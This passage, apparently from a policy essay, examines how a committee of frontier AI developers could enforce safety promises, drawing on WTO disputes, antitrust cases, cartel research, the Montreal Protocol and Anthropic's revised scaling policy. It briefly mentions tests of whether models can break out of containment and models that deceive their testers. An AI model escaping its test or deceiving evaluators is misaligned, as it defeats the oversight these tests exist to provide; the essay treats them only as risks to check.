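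Canada then asked to retaliate by about C$3.07 billion a year and Mexico by US$713 million. In December 2015 the arbitrator allowed C$1.05 billion and US$228 million, roughly a third of what each had requested. Congress repealed the labelling requirement for beef and pork later that month, before either country had imposed any retaliatory tariffs.

The cap stopped the winners from exaggerating their losses and gave American exporters a definite, believable figure to show Congress. But the case took seven years, and Canadian and Mexican farmers got nothing for the sales they lost in that time, because WTO remedies aren't retroactive. An AI developer could release several generations of models in seven years.

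The method also works badly when the winner is weak. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling and asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. In 2007 the arbitrator allowed $21 million, and a decade later the United States had still not complied. If each AI developer had to carry out its own sanctions, a small member that won a case against Google would be in much the same position. A deposit with a bank works equally well whoever brings the complaint.

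### What happened after December 2019

Successive American administrations complained that the WTO's Appellate Body missed its deadlines and created obligations that governments had never accepted. The United States disabled the body in December 2019 by blocking appointments, but stayed in the WTO and kept its right to bring cases.

Panels still hear disputes, but a report under appeal cannot become binding until the appeal is over. A government that loses can therefore block the ruling by appealing to a body with no judges. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after losing a case to the EU over its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did it in January 2023, after losing several cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs.

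Other members have partly repaired the damage. In April 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members agree in advance that three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten will hear appeals in disputes between them. By mid-2025 it covered more than fifty WTO members, counting each EU country, but not the United States. It decided its first appeal in 2022, in a dispute between Colombia and the EU over duties on frozen chips. The EU also changed its law in 2021 so that it can retaliate when an opponent appeals to the empty Appellate Body. This restores some pressure, but it also lets the EU decide for itself when to retaliate, which the WTO's procedure was supposed to prevent.

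Although the Americans had no veto over verdicts, they could block them by vetoing appointments of appeal judges, because a pending appeal suspended the ruling. A committee of AI developers could prevent this by stating in its agreement that the original decision becomes final if no appeal panel is sitting within thirty days. That would not remove the reason for the blockade, though. A powerful member that believes the judges are exceeding their authority will look for another way out, and it may leave. It would be wise to let a large majority of members overrule an interpretation for future cases, while leaving the decided case alone.

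### Testing the rules a committee might adopt

Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist behind the 1992 experiment, also studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations. She found that their penalties usually started small and rose for more serious or repeated offences. In some Japanese villages, guards who caught someone breaking the rules for common land might settle for a gift of sake, while a persistent offender could face banishment. With a mild first penalty, a community can let an offender know that someone is watching without making an enemy of a person who was careless or desperate.

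This evidence comes largely from communities that lasted, whose members could expect to catch a repeat offender before he ruined the pasture. A frontier developer may do serious harm with its first breach. If every first breach brought only a warning, each member could release one untested model without further penalty. So penalties should rise with the danger of the breach as well as with the number of offences. A member might receive a private notice for a late report, lose part of its deposit for skipping a test, and lose nearly all of it for releasing a model despite an order to stop.

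A fixed cap on penalties limits how far a quarrel can escalate and makes it easier for companies to sign. But the WTO's formula, which limits retaliation to the harm done, would be too weak here. In the earlier deposit example, a penalty limited to the $500 million profit would be half of the $1 billion needed to deter an early release. Members should agree on the formula before anyone is accused, because afterwards the accused company would push for a lower figure than its rivals would.

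A sanction with an end date gives the offender less reason to fight or leave, because it can wait the sanction out. The sanction must still last long enough that the breach wasn't worthwhile, so its minimum length has to allow for the detection lag, as in the earlier calculation. The WTO ends retaliation when the losing government complies, which makes sense for a tariff or a label that the government can withdraw. A developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights, so its suspension should run for a fixed term, with a condition such as completing the skipped tests.

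A sanctioned company's rights should return automatically when the term is over and an outside evaluator confirms that it has met the condition. Its return should not depend on a vote by its competitors, who might benefit from its absence. The finding can stay on the record and count against the company for a few years if it offends again. After that it should lapse, because otherwise a company with an old finding against it would have less to lose from another violation than its peers would.

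Letting a company appeal to people outside the membership answers the complaint that its rivals convicted it out of self-interest. Three arbitrators with no ties to the industry could check whether the evidence supports the finding, whether the penalty is within the cap, and whether a judge should have stood down. The fact-finder should also be able to appeal, since otherwise wrongful acquittals would never be corrected. The bank could freeze the disputed part of the deposit until the arbitrators decide. An order to halt a release would have to stay in force during the appeal, because the release could not be undone if the committee won. That would be unfair to a company that turned out to be innocent, though a thirty-day limit on appeals would reduce the unfairness.

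Laboratory experiments give some support to a ban on private retaliation. According to Engelmann and Nikiforakis, punishment raised earnings when its targets could not avenge it, but they found no such gain in a 30-round game that allowed revenge. WTO members promise not to retaliate without permission, but that promise restrained the two largest traders only as long as each preferred the procedure to a fight. In July 2018 the United States put tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods without the WTO's permission, and China answered the same day with tariffs of its own. A panel ruled against the American tariffs in 2020, and the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear the case.

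### The ways AI developers can hit back

The students could retaliate only by paying to reduce someone's earnings, which a rule can easily forbid. Developers can retaliate in subtler ways, and a committee can limit some of these much better than others.

| Means | What members could promise | What would still be possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | To take disputes about a ruling to the agreed arbitrators first | Claims of bias or illegal collusion, and suits about unrelated matters |
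| Hiring a rival's staff | Very little, since a promise not to hire would hurt the staff and could be illegal | Large offers to the accuser's safety team |
| Access to models and cloud services | To keep existing contracts on the same terms for a year after a ruling | Refusing new capacity, or giving slower service |
| Lobbying | To disclose what they ask governments to do about the committee | Asking a government to investigate or weaken the committee |
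| Public accusation | To publish the finding and the offender's reply together | Leaks, and unrelated attacks on the accuser's record |

A rule could achieve most by covering access to models. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for comparing models and testing their safety. The episode shows how easily one developer can shut another out, and that a supplier can exempt safety work when it does, although this cutoff was not retaliation for a committee ruling.

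Losing cloud computing is more serious, because it may force a developer to interrupt its training and its service to customers. Under a one-year standstill, Google would have to show an outside arbitrator a good reason, such as an unpaid bill, before changing its supply terms for Anthropic. This puts the burden of proof on the company that has the power to retaliate and knows why it acted. A supplier could still delay an expansion and blame a shortage, so the arbitrator would need to compare how it treated other customers.

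Restricting public accusations could make everyone less safe by silencing a sanctioned company that knows of a real hazard at the company that accused it. The sanctioned company should be free to warn the public and file its own complaint. The fact-finder, not the committee, should decide whether that complaint goes forward. The original penalty should continue in the meantime, so that companies can't delay punishment by accusing someone else.

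Lobbying is the hardest to contain. An agreement among members cannot limit a government's power to intervene, and the company with the best connections will often be one of the largest. If members have to disclose their lobbying, the others can at least respond to what a company tells officials.

Any ban on retaliation needs a penalty reserved for it. Suppose the penalty for the original breach is capped at $1 billion and each member's deposit is also $1 billion. A company that has lost its whole deposit can retaliate without risking any more money. If the deposit is $1.5 billion and the last $500 million can be forfeited only for retaliation, a company that has received the maximum penalty for the breach still has $500 million to lose by retaliating.

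## Keeping the committee within competition law

A company that loses its deposit can also sue, and its strongest claim may be that its competitors worked together to hurt it. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade", though courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A business that proves it was harmed by such an agreement can collect three times its losses. The Justice Department, the FTC and state attorneys general can sue too, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

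Courts and regulators are suspicious of agreements between competitors because these agreements usually harm customers. If rivals agree to make less of a product, its price goes up. If they shut out a newcomer, buyers lose a choice that might have been cheaper or better. A peer-enforcement committee can look like both kinds of agreement, since it may delay its members' products and take benefits away from a competitor.

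### Conduct condemned outright and conduct weighed for its effects

Courts treat price fixing, market sharing and limits on output as illegal *per se*, or in themselves. Once the accuser proves such an agreement exists, the companies can't defend it by showing that it did some good. Judges assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Most American antitrust (competition law) cases fall under the rule of reason, according to Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

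An agreement that would normally be illegal in itself can get the gentler treatment if it is a necessary part of a genuine joint project. Sports teams, for example, must agree on the size of the field and the number of players to have a contest to sell. In comments on possible new federal guidelines, the American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) urged the government to preserve this approach.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because a catastrophe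 would hurt people who had never dealt with them. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out whether it would be. A committee would do better to argue that its tests improve the product, or help customers compare products, than to argue that competition has become too dangerous.

This makes the earlier example of a promise, two months of testing before every release, legally awkward, because competitors that agree on a minimum delay are agreeing on when products reach the market. The law firm Holland & Knight says a promise to slow down together looks very different to a court from joint safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable. It would be safer to require the test itself, such as the 200 attempts to make a model break out, and let each company release its model once it passes. A company that can do the work properly in nine days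 then benefits from being efficient. The drawback is that outsiders would need the logs to check compliance, rather than just a calendar.

### Four Supreme Court cases on private punishment

The Fashion Originators' Guild, the body most like a peer-enforcement committee, lost its competition-law case. In the 1930s this association of American dressmakers and textile firms wanted to stop cheaper firms from copying its members' designs, which neither patent nor copyright law protected. Members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The guild sent inspectors into shops, ran tribunals with a right of appeal to decide whether a dress was a copy, audited its members' books and fined those who broke the rules. About 12,000 shops agreed to cooperate, more than half because they feared losing their supplies. Guild members sold over 60% of the more expensive dresses.

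The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the guild in 1941. It held that the FTC had not needed to hear evidence about the harm copying did, and it objected that the guild had set up a private government with its own courts. So careful procedure doesn't make a boycott lawful if its purpose is unlawful. For AI developers, the riskiest plan considered so far is to have chip and cloud suppliers cut off an offender, because it would bring other businesses into a boycott, as the guild did with shops. A supplier that independently decides to sell only to companies meeting a published standard faces less legal risk.

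Procedure mattered more in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer, did not belong to the exchange but had direct telephone lines to firms that did. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to disconnect him without warning, then refused to give him reasons or a hearing. The court held that this would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. Federal law required the exchange to police its members, which could excuse some collective action, but only as much as that duty made necessary. The duty did not require the exchange to act in secret, so Silver won. A committee should give the accused notice, reasons and a chance to answer. Even then, a voluntary committee would lack the statutory duty that the exchange could cite in its defense.

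In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court said that the lack of a hearing does not by itself make an expulsion illegal. About 100 office-supply shops owned a wholesale cooperative, which expelled one of them, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices but lost its share of the profits. The court said that judges should treat an expulsion as automatically illegal only if the group has market power or exclusive access to something that competitors need. It sent the case back for the lower court to check whether the cooperative had either.

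Expelling a large developer is a deterrent only if the committee controls something the developer can't easily get elsewhere, but expulsion is also most likely to be illegal when the committee has that control. A deposit largely avoids this problem, because a company that forfeits money can still buy chips, train models and sell them.

*Allied Tube* (1988) concerned a 1980 vote by the National Fire Protection Association on whether its electrical code, which many American governments adopt as law, should allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies broke none of the association's rules. The largest of them, Allied Tube, argued that it had only been trying to influence the law, which American companies are free to do even for selfish reasons. The court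 held that this freedom did not cover packing a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result. AI developers that write a common safety test could likewise choose one that their own models pass easily. This is another reason for the committee to have an independent majority, which should approve the tests as well as decide the cases.

An independent majority makes the committee's decisions easier to defend, but a court would still examine the companies' promise to obey the committee, because that promise is an agreement between competitors.

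### When government supervision protects a committee

A state government's approval can protect private conduct from federal antitrust law, but only under strict conditions. The board in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) was an official state agency, but six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. It sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters, most of them to businesses that whitened teeth more cheaply than dentists did. The Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people who compete in the market it regulates has no immunity unless the state actively supervises it.

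Active supervision means that an official who is not a competitor reviews the substance of a decision and can veto or change it. A power that the official never uses does not count. The state must also have made clear that it intends to replace competition with regulation. A state could pass a law stating this intent for AI developers and have an official review each of the committee's rulings. Review would lengthen the detection lag, so the law would need a deadline for each review, perhaps two weeks. It would also make the committee partly a regulator, and some members may have joined to avoid regulation.

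Informal encouragement from the federal government offers much weaker protection. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of a buying programme that propped up petrol prices. The Supreme Court said this approval gave them no immunity because Congress had not authorised it. President Trump's signature on the White House Accord would give no more protection. FINRA can discipline its members because a federal statute provides for it and the SEC can review its disciplinary decisions. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned industry body modelled on FINRA, but copying FINRA's structure would not give it FINRA's legal position, which only Congress could grant.

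### The committee's possible acts, from safest to riskiest

The cases suggest a rough order of risk. It is a judgment about American law, not a list of settled rules.

| Act | Risk | Main reason | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Low | A technical warning says little about prices or plans | An outsider removes release dates, costs and customers' names |
| Common safety tests | Low to moderate | Tests help buyers, but can favour whoever wrote them | Independent members approve each test, and each company chooses its release date |
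| Publishing findings | Low to moderate | Customers can ignore a finding, though it may be unfair | The committee prints the company's reply and asks nobody to stop dealing with it |
| Fines | Same as the rule they enforce | A fine for releasing early looks like a cartel policing its members | Fines apply only to skipped tests and false reports |
| Expulsion | Moderate, or high if membership controls something essential | The expelled company may be unable to compete | Safety warnings, chips and cloud services stay outside the membership benefits |
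| Agreed pauses | High | Competitors are limiting output | A law orders the pause |

Information about threats is safe to share mainly because it leaves out strategic information. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, proposes presuming that an exchange is lawful if the information is not strategic, is old enough and combines many companies' data. A warning that one company's model broke out of its test yesterday is recent and concerns only that company, so the committee would have to argue that the warning is not strategic. Felstead adds that access to a competitor's unreleased model could itself reveal something about the market. A separate fact-finder reduces this danger too.

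Courts have given some support to groups that publish findings. In 1989 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict in favour of an eye doctors' academy that had called a new operation "experimental". Doctors who performed the operation had lost business, but the academy had not stopped anyone from offering it. A committee that publishes an honest finding about a company and leaves customers to decide could also argue that it had not stopped anyone from doing business. It could not argue this if its members had also agreed to stop dealing with the company.

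The legal risk of a pause depends on how it comes about. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides alone, because there is no agreement for a court to condemn, and no risk if a law requires the pause. A contract between companies to pause could be illegal in itself. In an intermediate version, one outside auditor tests every company's models, and if one company's model fails, all the companies must stop. Felstead finds this easier to defend if the tests leave the auditor no discretion, but one company's failure would still limit what the others can produce.

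He also identifies a problem that affects every enforceable promise. The commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties that make a pause believable are also excellent evidence that the companies had an agreement. A committee can't avoid this by being vague, because peers fail to enforce vague promises, so it has to write down promises that it would be willing to show a judge.

An order that stops one company's release because the company skipped its tests is less like a limit on output, since the other companies carry on as before. But its competitors obviously benefit, so the court would look closely at who gave the order and why. Only the independent members should issue such orders, and each order should end as soon as the company completes the tests.

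### What existing statutes and official letters cover

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects joint research. Judges must assess a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement owe only actual damages, not triple damages, if they lose an antitrust suit. They may also recover legal costs if they win. Felstead says that designing tests together would probably qualify.

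The act protects a committee's research better than its enforcement, much of which it would not cover. It excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute products that the venture itself did not develop, and Felstead thinks this leaves pauses unprotected. It also excludes exchanges of commercial information, such as prices and costs, that the venture doesn't reasonably need. A 2004 amendment protects organisations that write voluntary standards through an open and balanced process, but not the companies taking part in them. Felstead suggests that Congress add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

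The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats. But it doesn't cover biological risks or a model that deceives its testers, and it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the act to 2035, though by early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version.

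Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a similar exemption for AI. It would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported the attempt to attach it to the same bill. As described, the exemption would cover warnings between members but not penalties or pauses.

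There is little official guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. They asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentator's newsletter from aicentral. Under the old guidelines, the agencies generally did not challenge collaborations whose members held no more than 20% of the market. The International Center for Law & Economics, which wants that protection back, notes that it never applied to agreements that are illegal in themselves. The protection also suits a safety committee badly, because the committee does more good when it includes every leading developer, and those companies together would hold far more than 20% of the market.

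A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may reply that it has no present intention of challenging the plan, decline to say, or indicate that it might sue. A favourable letter is valuable, but it covers only the conduct the company described, and the department can change its mind. The letter also doesn't bind state attorneys general or private parties, although courts may find official guidance persuasive, according to Mondaq, a site for lawyers' commentary.

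### The European Union

EU law makes a similar distinction between agreements whose object is to restrict competition and those that only have that effect. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains, in a discussion of pricing software, that the European Commission can find a breach based on coordinated behaviour or an exchange of information, without proving a formal agreement. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

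Companies have a defence in the EU if their agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. A special regulation automatically protects some joint research, but it generally doesn't protect agreements to limit output.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The agreement was illegal because it limited how good the technology could get; working together to improve it would have been lawful. An AI committee therefore has a much better legal case if it sets a minimum level of safety that members can exceed than if it sets a maximum level of capability.

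### The dispute over an exemption

In his September 2026 essay on pacing, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company needed no waiver for its safety discussions with Anthropic and Google. These positions are compatible because talking about safety carries far less legal risk than agreeing to slow down.

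The developers' best argument is that legal doubt deters even lawful cooperation. Suppose a company thinks it has a 2% chance of losing a lawsuit in which customers would claim losses of $10 billion, which the court would triple. The company would bear an expected cost of $600 million but share the safety benefit with everyone, so it may sensibly stay out of the committee even though its lawyers expect to win.

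Officials from both parties reply that the law already allows what safety requires. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Regulation could keep newcomers out while the exemption let the established companies stop competing with one another. Mondaq quotes three others:

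- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that cleared the sharing of technical information about cyber threats.
- Jonathan Kanter, who held Woodward's job under President Biden, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and that companies can make safe products without coordinating.
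- Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said that existing laws already deal with dangerous or untested products.

The officials are convincing about shared warnings and tests, but less convincing about pacing. A company is free to slow down alone, but Anthropic argues that this would only change which company is ahead. If companies slow down together, a customer could still sue them for triple damages, even after a friendly meeting at the Justice Department. But current law possibly forbidding a joint slowdown is not by itself a reason to permit one, because Congress could instead order the slowdown and enforce it.

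Critics suspect the companies' motives. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a small group of companies with shared commercial interests writing them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller companies fear an exemption would strengthen the largest developers.

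The cartel charge deserves an answer because developers could profit from an agreement to slow down whether or not it made anyone safer. Suppose five developers each train a new model every year at a cost of $5 billion, mainly because the others do. If they agree to train one every two years instead, each saves $2.5 billion a year on average, and customers have no better model to switch to.

The leading developers would profit much less from a pause if outsiders kept going. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that models with published weights were about four months behind the best closed American ones. The leaders could therefore lose their advantage if they alone paused for six months. That risk is evidence against a purely selfish motive for pausing, unless the leaders also obtain rules that hold back everyone else, the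 combination Ferguson warned about. In the same article, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many of the developers' fears are genuine but thinks commercial considerations also matter.

Gomez has his own interest, since Cohere competes with the companies he accuses. But his objection to who writes the rules would hold even if those companies had good motives. A testing programme that costs $60 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue from a developer that earns $60 billion, but 12% from one that earns $500 million. The larger company might sincerely consider the programme cheap. An independent majority could scale the tests to the danger of each model, so that a small company with a less capable model would pay for less testing.

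Antitrust specialists have tended to fall between the two camps. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of them about coordinated rollouts of new AI capabilities, and most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. One respondent said that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another preferred guidance to a statute because officials can change it more easily as the technology develops. Miller, a practising lawyer, also sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than the argument about waivers suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

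The most practical first step would be to ask for a review letter covering shared warnings, common tests, an outside fact-finder and fines for skipping a test. The request should include the committee's full rules, including its voting procedure and the maximum penalty. It should leave out pauses, because including them could lead the department to refuse the whole plan. If the members later decided they needed the power to order a joint pause, the letter would not cover it, and they would have to go to Congress.

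## Dealing with non-members, leavers and members who fall short

Official approval would let a committee do its work, but it can't make a company join or stay, or give it the means to keep its promises. A rival that never joins can release models while the members are still testing theirs. A member can leave, or rewrite its promise until it requires very little. A member can also want to comply but lack the people or the technology.

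Each of these problems makes the others worse. An outsider that takes customers from the members makes the promise more expensive to keep, so more members think about leaving. A company that leaves becomes another outsider, one that knows how the others test their models. If the committee excuses a member that can't comply, the rest may suspect that the member never tried and relax their own efforts, but punishing the member harshly may drive it out.

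### What usually ended cartels

Cartels offer a long record of agreements that each member could profit by breaking. The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the research on them in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). Cartels lasted about five years on average, but few were close to the average. Many collapsed within a year, and many others survived for more than ten.

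Cheating ended some cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels had more trouble with new firms entering the market and with adjusting their agreements when conditions changed. Quarrels over market shares and other terms affected nearly every cartel in their case studies and ended about a quarter of the cartel episodes. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), their study of more recent international cartels, found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when sales shifted were less likely to collapse, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Retaliation may have been a symptom of a failing cartel rather than the cause.

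A five-year life would be more than enough for some AI agreements. If the contest between developers has a 20% chance of ending each quarter, as in the earlier example, it lasts five quarters on average. The cartels that failed in their first year are more worrying, because conditions in AI change much faster than they did in sugar or rail freight. An agreement should therefore have a scheduled review, perhaps every six months, at which a large majority can change the terms. Otherwise a member that finds the terms outdated can get new ones only by threatening to leave.

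### How the Montreal Protocol brought countries in

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a treaty to protect the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Its members agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Each country was better off if the others stopped using CFCs, even if it kept using them itself.

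The treaty could not take effect until at least eleven countries or regional organisations, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption in 1986, had ratified it. This meant no country had to restrict its own industry while most of the market carried on as before. The treaty met this threshold in time to take effect on 1 January 1989.

It also limited trade with countries that stayed out. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from them, and from 1993 could not export CFCs to them. Later, members also had to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. But a non-member could trade like a member if it proved with its own data that it was obeying the rules, so the restrictions penalized unrestricted CFC use rather than refusal to sign.

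The threshold and the trade limits supported each other. If only a few small countries had joined, cutting off trade would have hurt them more than anyone else. Once countries with most of the market had joined, a country that stayed out lost most of its suppliers and customers. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that this made joining worthwhile for the remaining countries.

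The threat alone was not enough for poorer countries. Those that used little of the chemicals per person got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay these countries' extra compliance costs. The fund began with $160 million for three years and would grow by $80 million if China and India joined. Both joined within two years, and eventually every country in the world did.

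### Russia admits that it can't comply

Industrial countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1996. In May 1995, with the Russian economy in crisis, Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin asked the other members to give Russia and several of its neighbours more time.

The request went to the treaty's Implementation Committee, ten member states elected for two-year terms. A country can report itself to this committee if it has made a genuine effort and still expects to fail. The committee investigates, then drafts recommendations without that country's involvement, and a meeting of all the members decides. Russia had not formally reported itself, but the committee treated the letter as a self-report.

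That December, the members recommended international aid for Russia on condition that it supplied data and a plan for phasing out the chemicals. They also restricted its CFC exports, mostly to other former Soviet states. Russia objected to the restriction, but the meeting adopted the decision. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, and several Western governments then paid for much of the conversion. Russia's factories stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, about five years late.

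The export limit mattered because it kept Russia from profiting much from its own delay. A committee of AI developers could copy this. Suppose a member reports a month before a deadline that it can't yet protect its model weights to the agreed standard. The committee could give it a new deadline and lend it security engineers. The member could keep selling its existing models, but it couldn't train or release its next one until it met the standard. This would help companies that report real problems early, while a company that only wanted extra time for its next model would gain nothing by making up a problem.

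### What depended on substitutes and aid

Much of the treaty's success came from industry's ability to replace CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, was already working on alternatives and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and they could expect to sell the replacements. Members lost little by refusing to buy CFCs from outsiders because they were giving up CFCs anyway.

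A more capable AI model has no comparable substitute. A developer that delays one can offer customers only improvements to its old model, and customers can switch to an outsider's model within days. Refusing to deal with outsiders would also cost members more, since an outsider might be a large buyer of their chips or cloud services.

The threshold depended much less on substitutes, because a company is right to fear acting alone whatever the product. Aid was probably decisive for Russia, which could not easily have paid for the conversion itself and had a reason to admit its failure openly. Large AI developers have money, but a struggling member may need experienced staff from the others. INPO's members lent one another such staff, but competitors would be less willing to do so.

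The treaty also had an independent check that AI lacks, because scientists could measure banned gases in the air without entering factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for about five years, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

### Anthropic rewrites its pledge to pause

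Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of a developer changing its own promise. The first version, from September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. The company now expects to delay on its own only while it has a significant lead over its rivals.

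The main reason, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, is a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what every frontier developer does, and Anthropic argues that it would fall behind if it slowed down while the others did not.

Readers disagree somewhat about how much the old pledge promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". Readers of his piece on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether an earlier account of such commitments had meant a pause regardless of what others did. That account included delaying development "if needed", but also a concern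 that responsible companies might end up bound by rules that others ignored.

Anthropic's reason is serious, and cartel members would have recognised it. But when many readers overlook a promise's escape clause, the company can get credit for a strong commitment while staying as free as a weak one would leave it. Such a promise also gives rivals little to rely on. A developer deciding in 2025 whether to hold back a model could not have known how far it could rely on Anthropic's pledge. A committee's rules would at least have required Anthropic to give notice of the change and wait.

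#### Promising to stop if everyone else does

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a slowdown that it would join only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, expresses doubt that this condition could ever be met. Arithmetic supports that doubt, because one determined holdout is enough to release everyone. If a company has five rivals and each is 90% likely to comply, independently of the others, all five will comply only 59% of the time.

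A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives a numerical version of the argument against stopping alone. Suppose a company believes that advanced AI has about an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. If the others will carry on regardless, then by these estimates its withdrawal makes a disaster more likely. The argument is weak because every developer can believe this about itself. If all six companies think they are the careful one, they will all race, even though at most one of them can be right.

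A conditional promise can still work if someone else checks whether the condition holds. Two companies that each say "I will if you will" don't disagree. They need a common starting date and an outsider who can tell each that the other has begun.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) its next model. The company had planned to begin in November but would now wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more, while it worked on the model's alignment and on protecting its model weights. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, he wrote that the company had not suffered an incident and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also held back the general release of some advanced models.

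In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development enough to proceed safely, but not for the pause that Anthropic had once promised. He calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He describes six weeks as very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company with a three-month lead, six weeks is about half of that lead.

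Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The post also points out that the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, lists the delay among the risks to investors. The disclosure weakens the claim that the essay was news but makes the delay more believable, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal penalties. METR's staff, who already work inside Anthropic, might be able to confirm the dates.

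The cost of the delay is harder to estimate. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had new products to sell. Its share price rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

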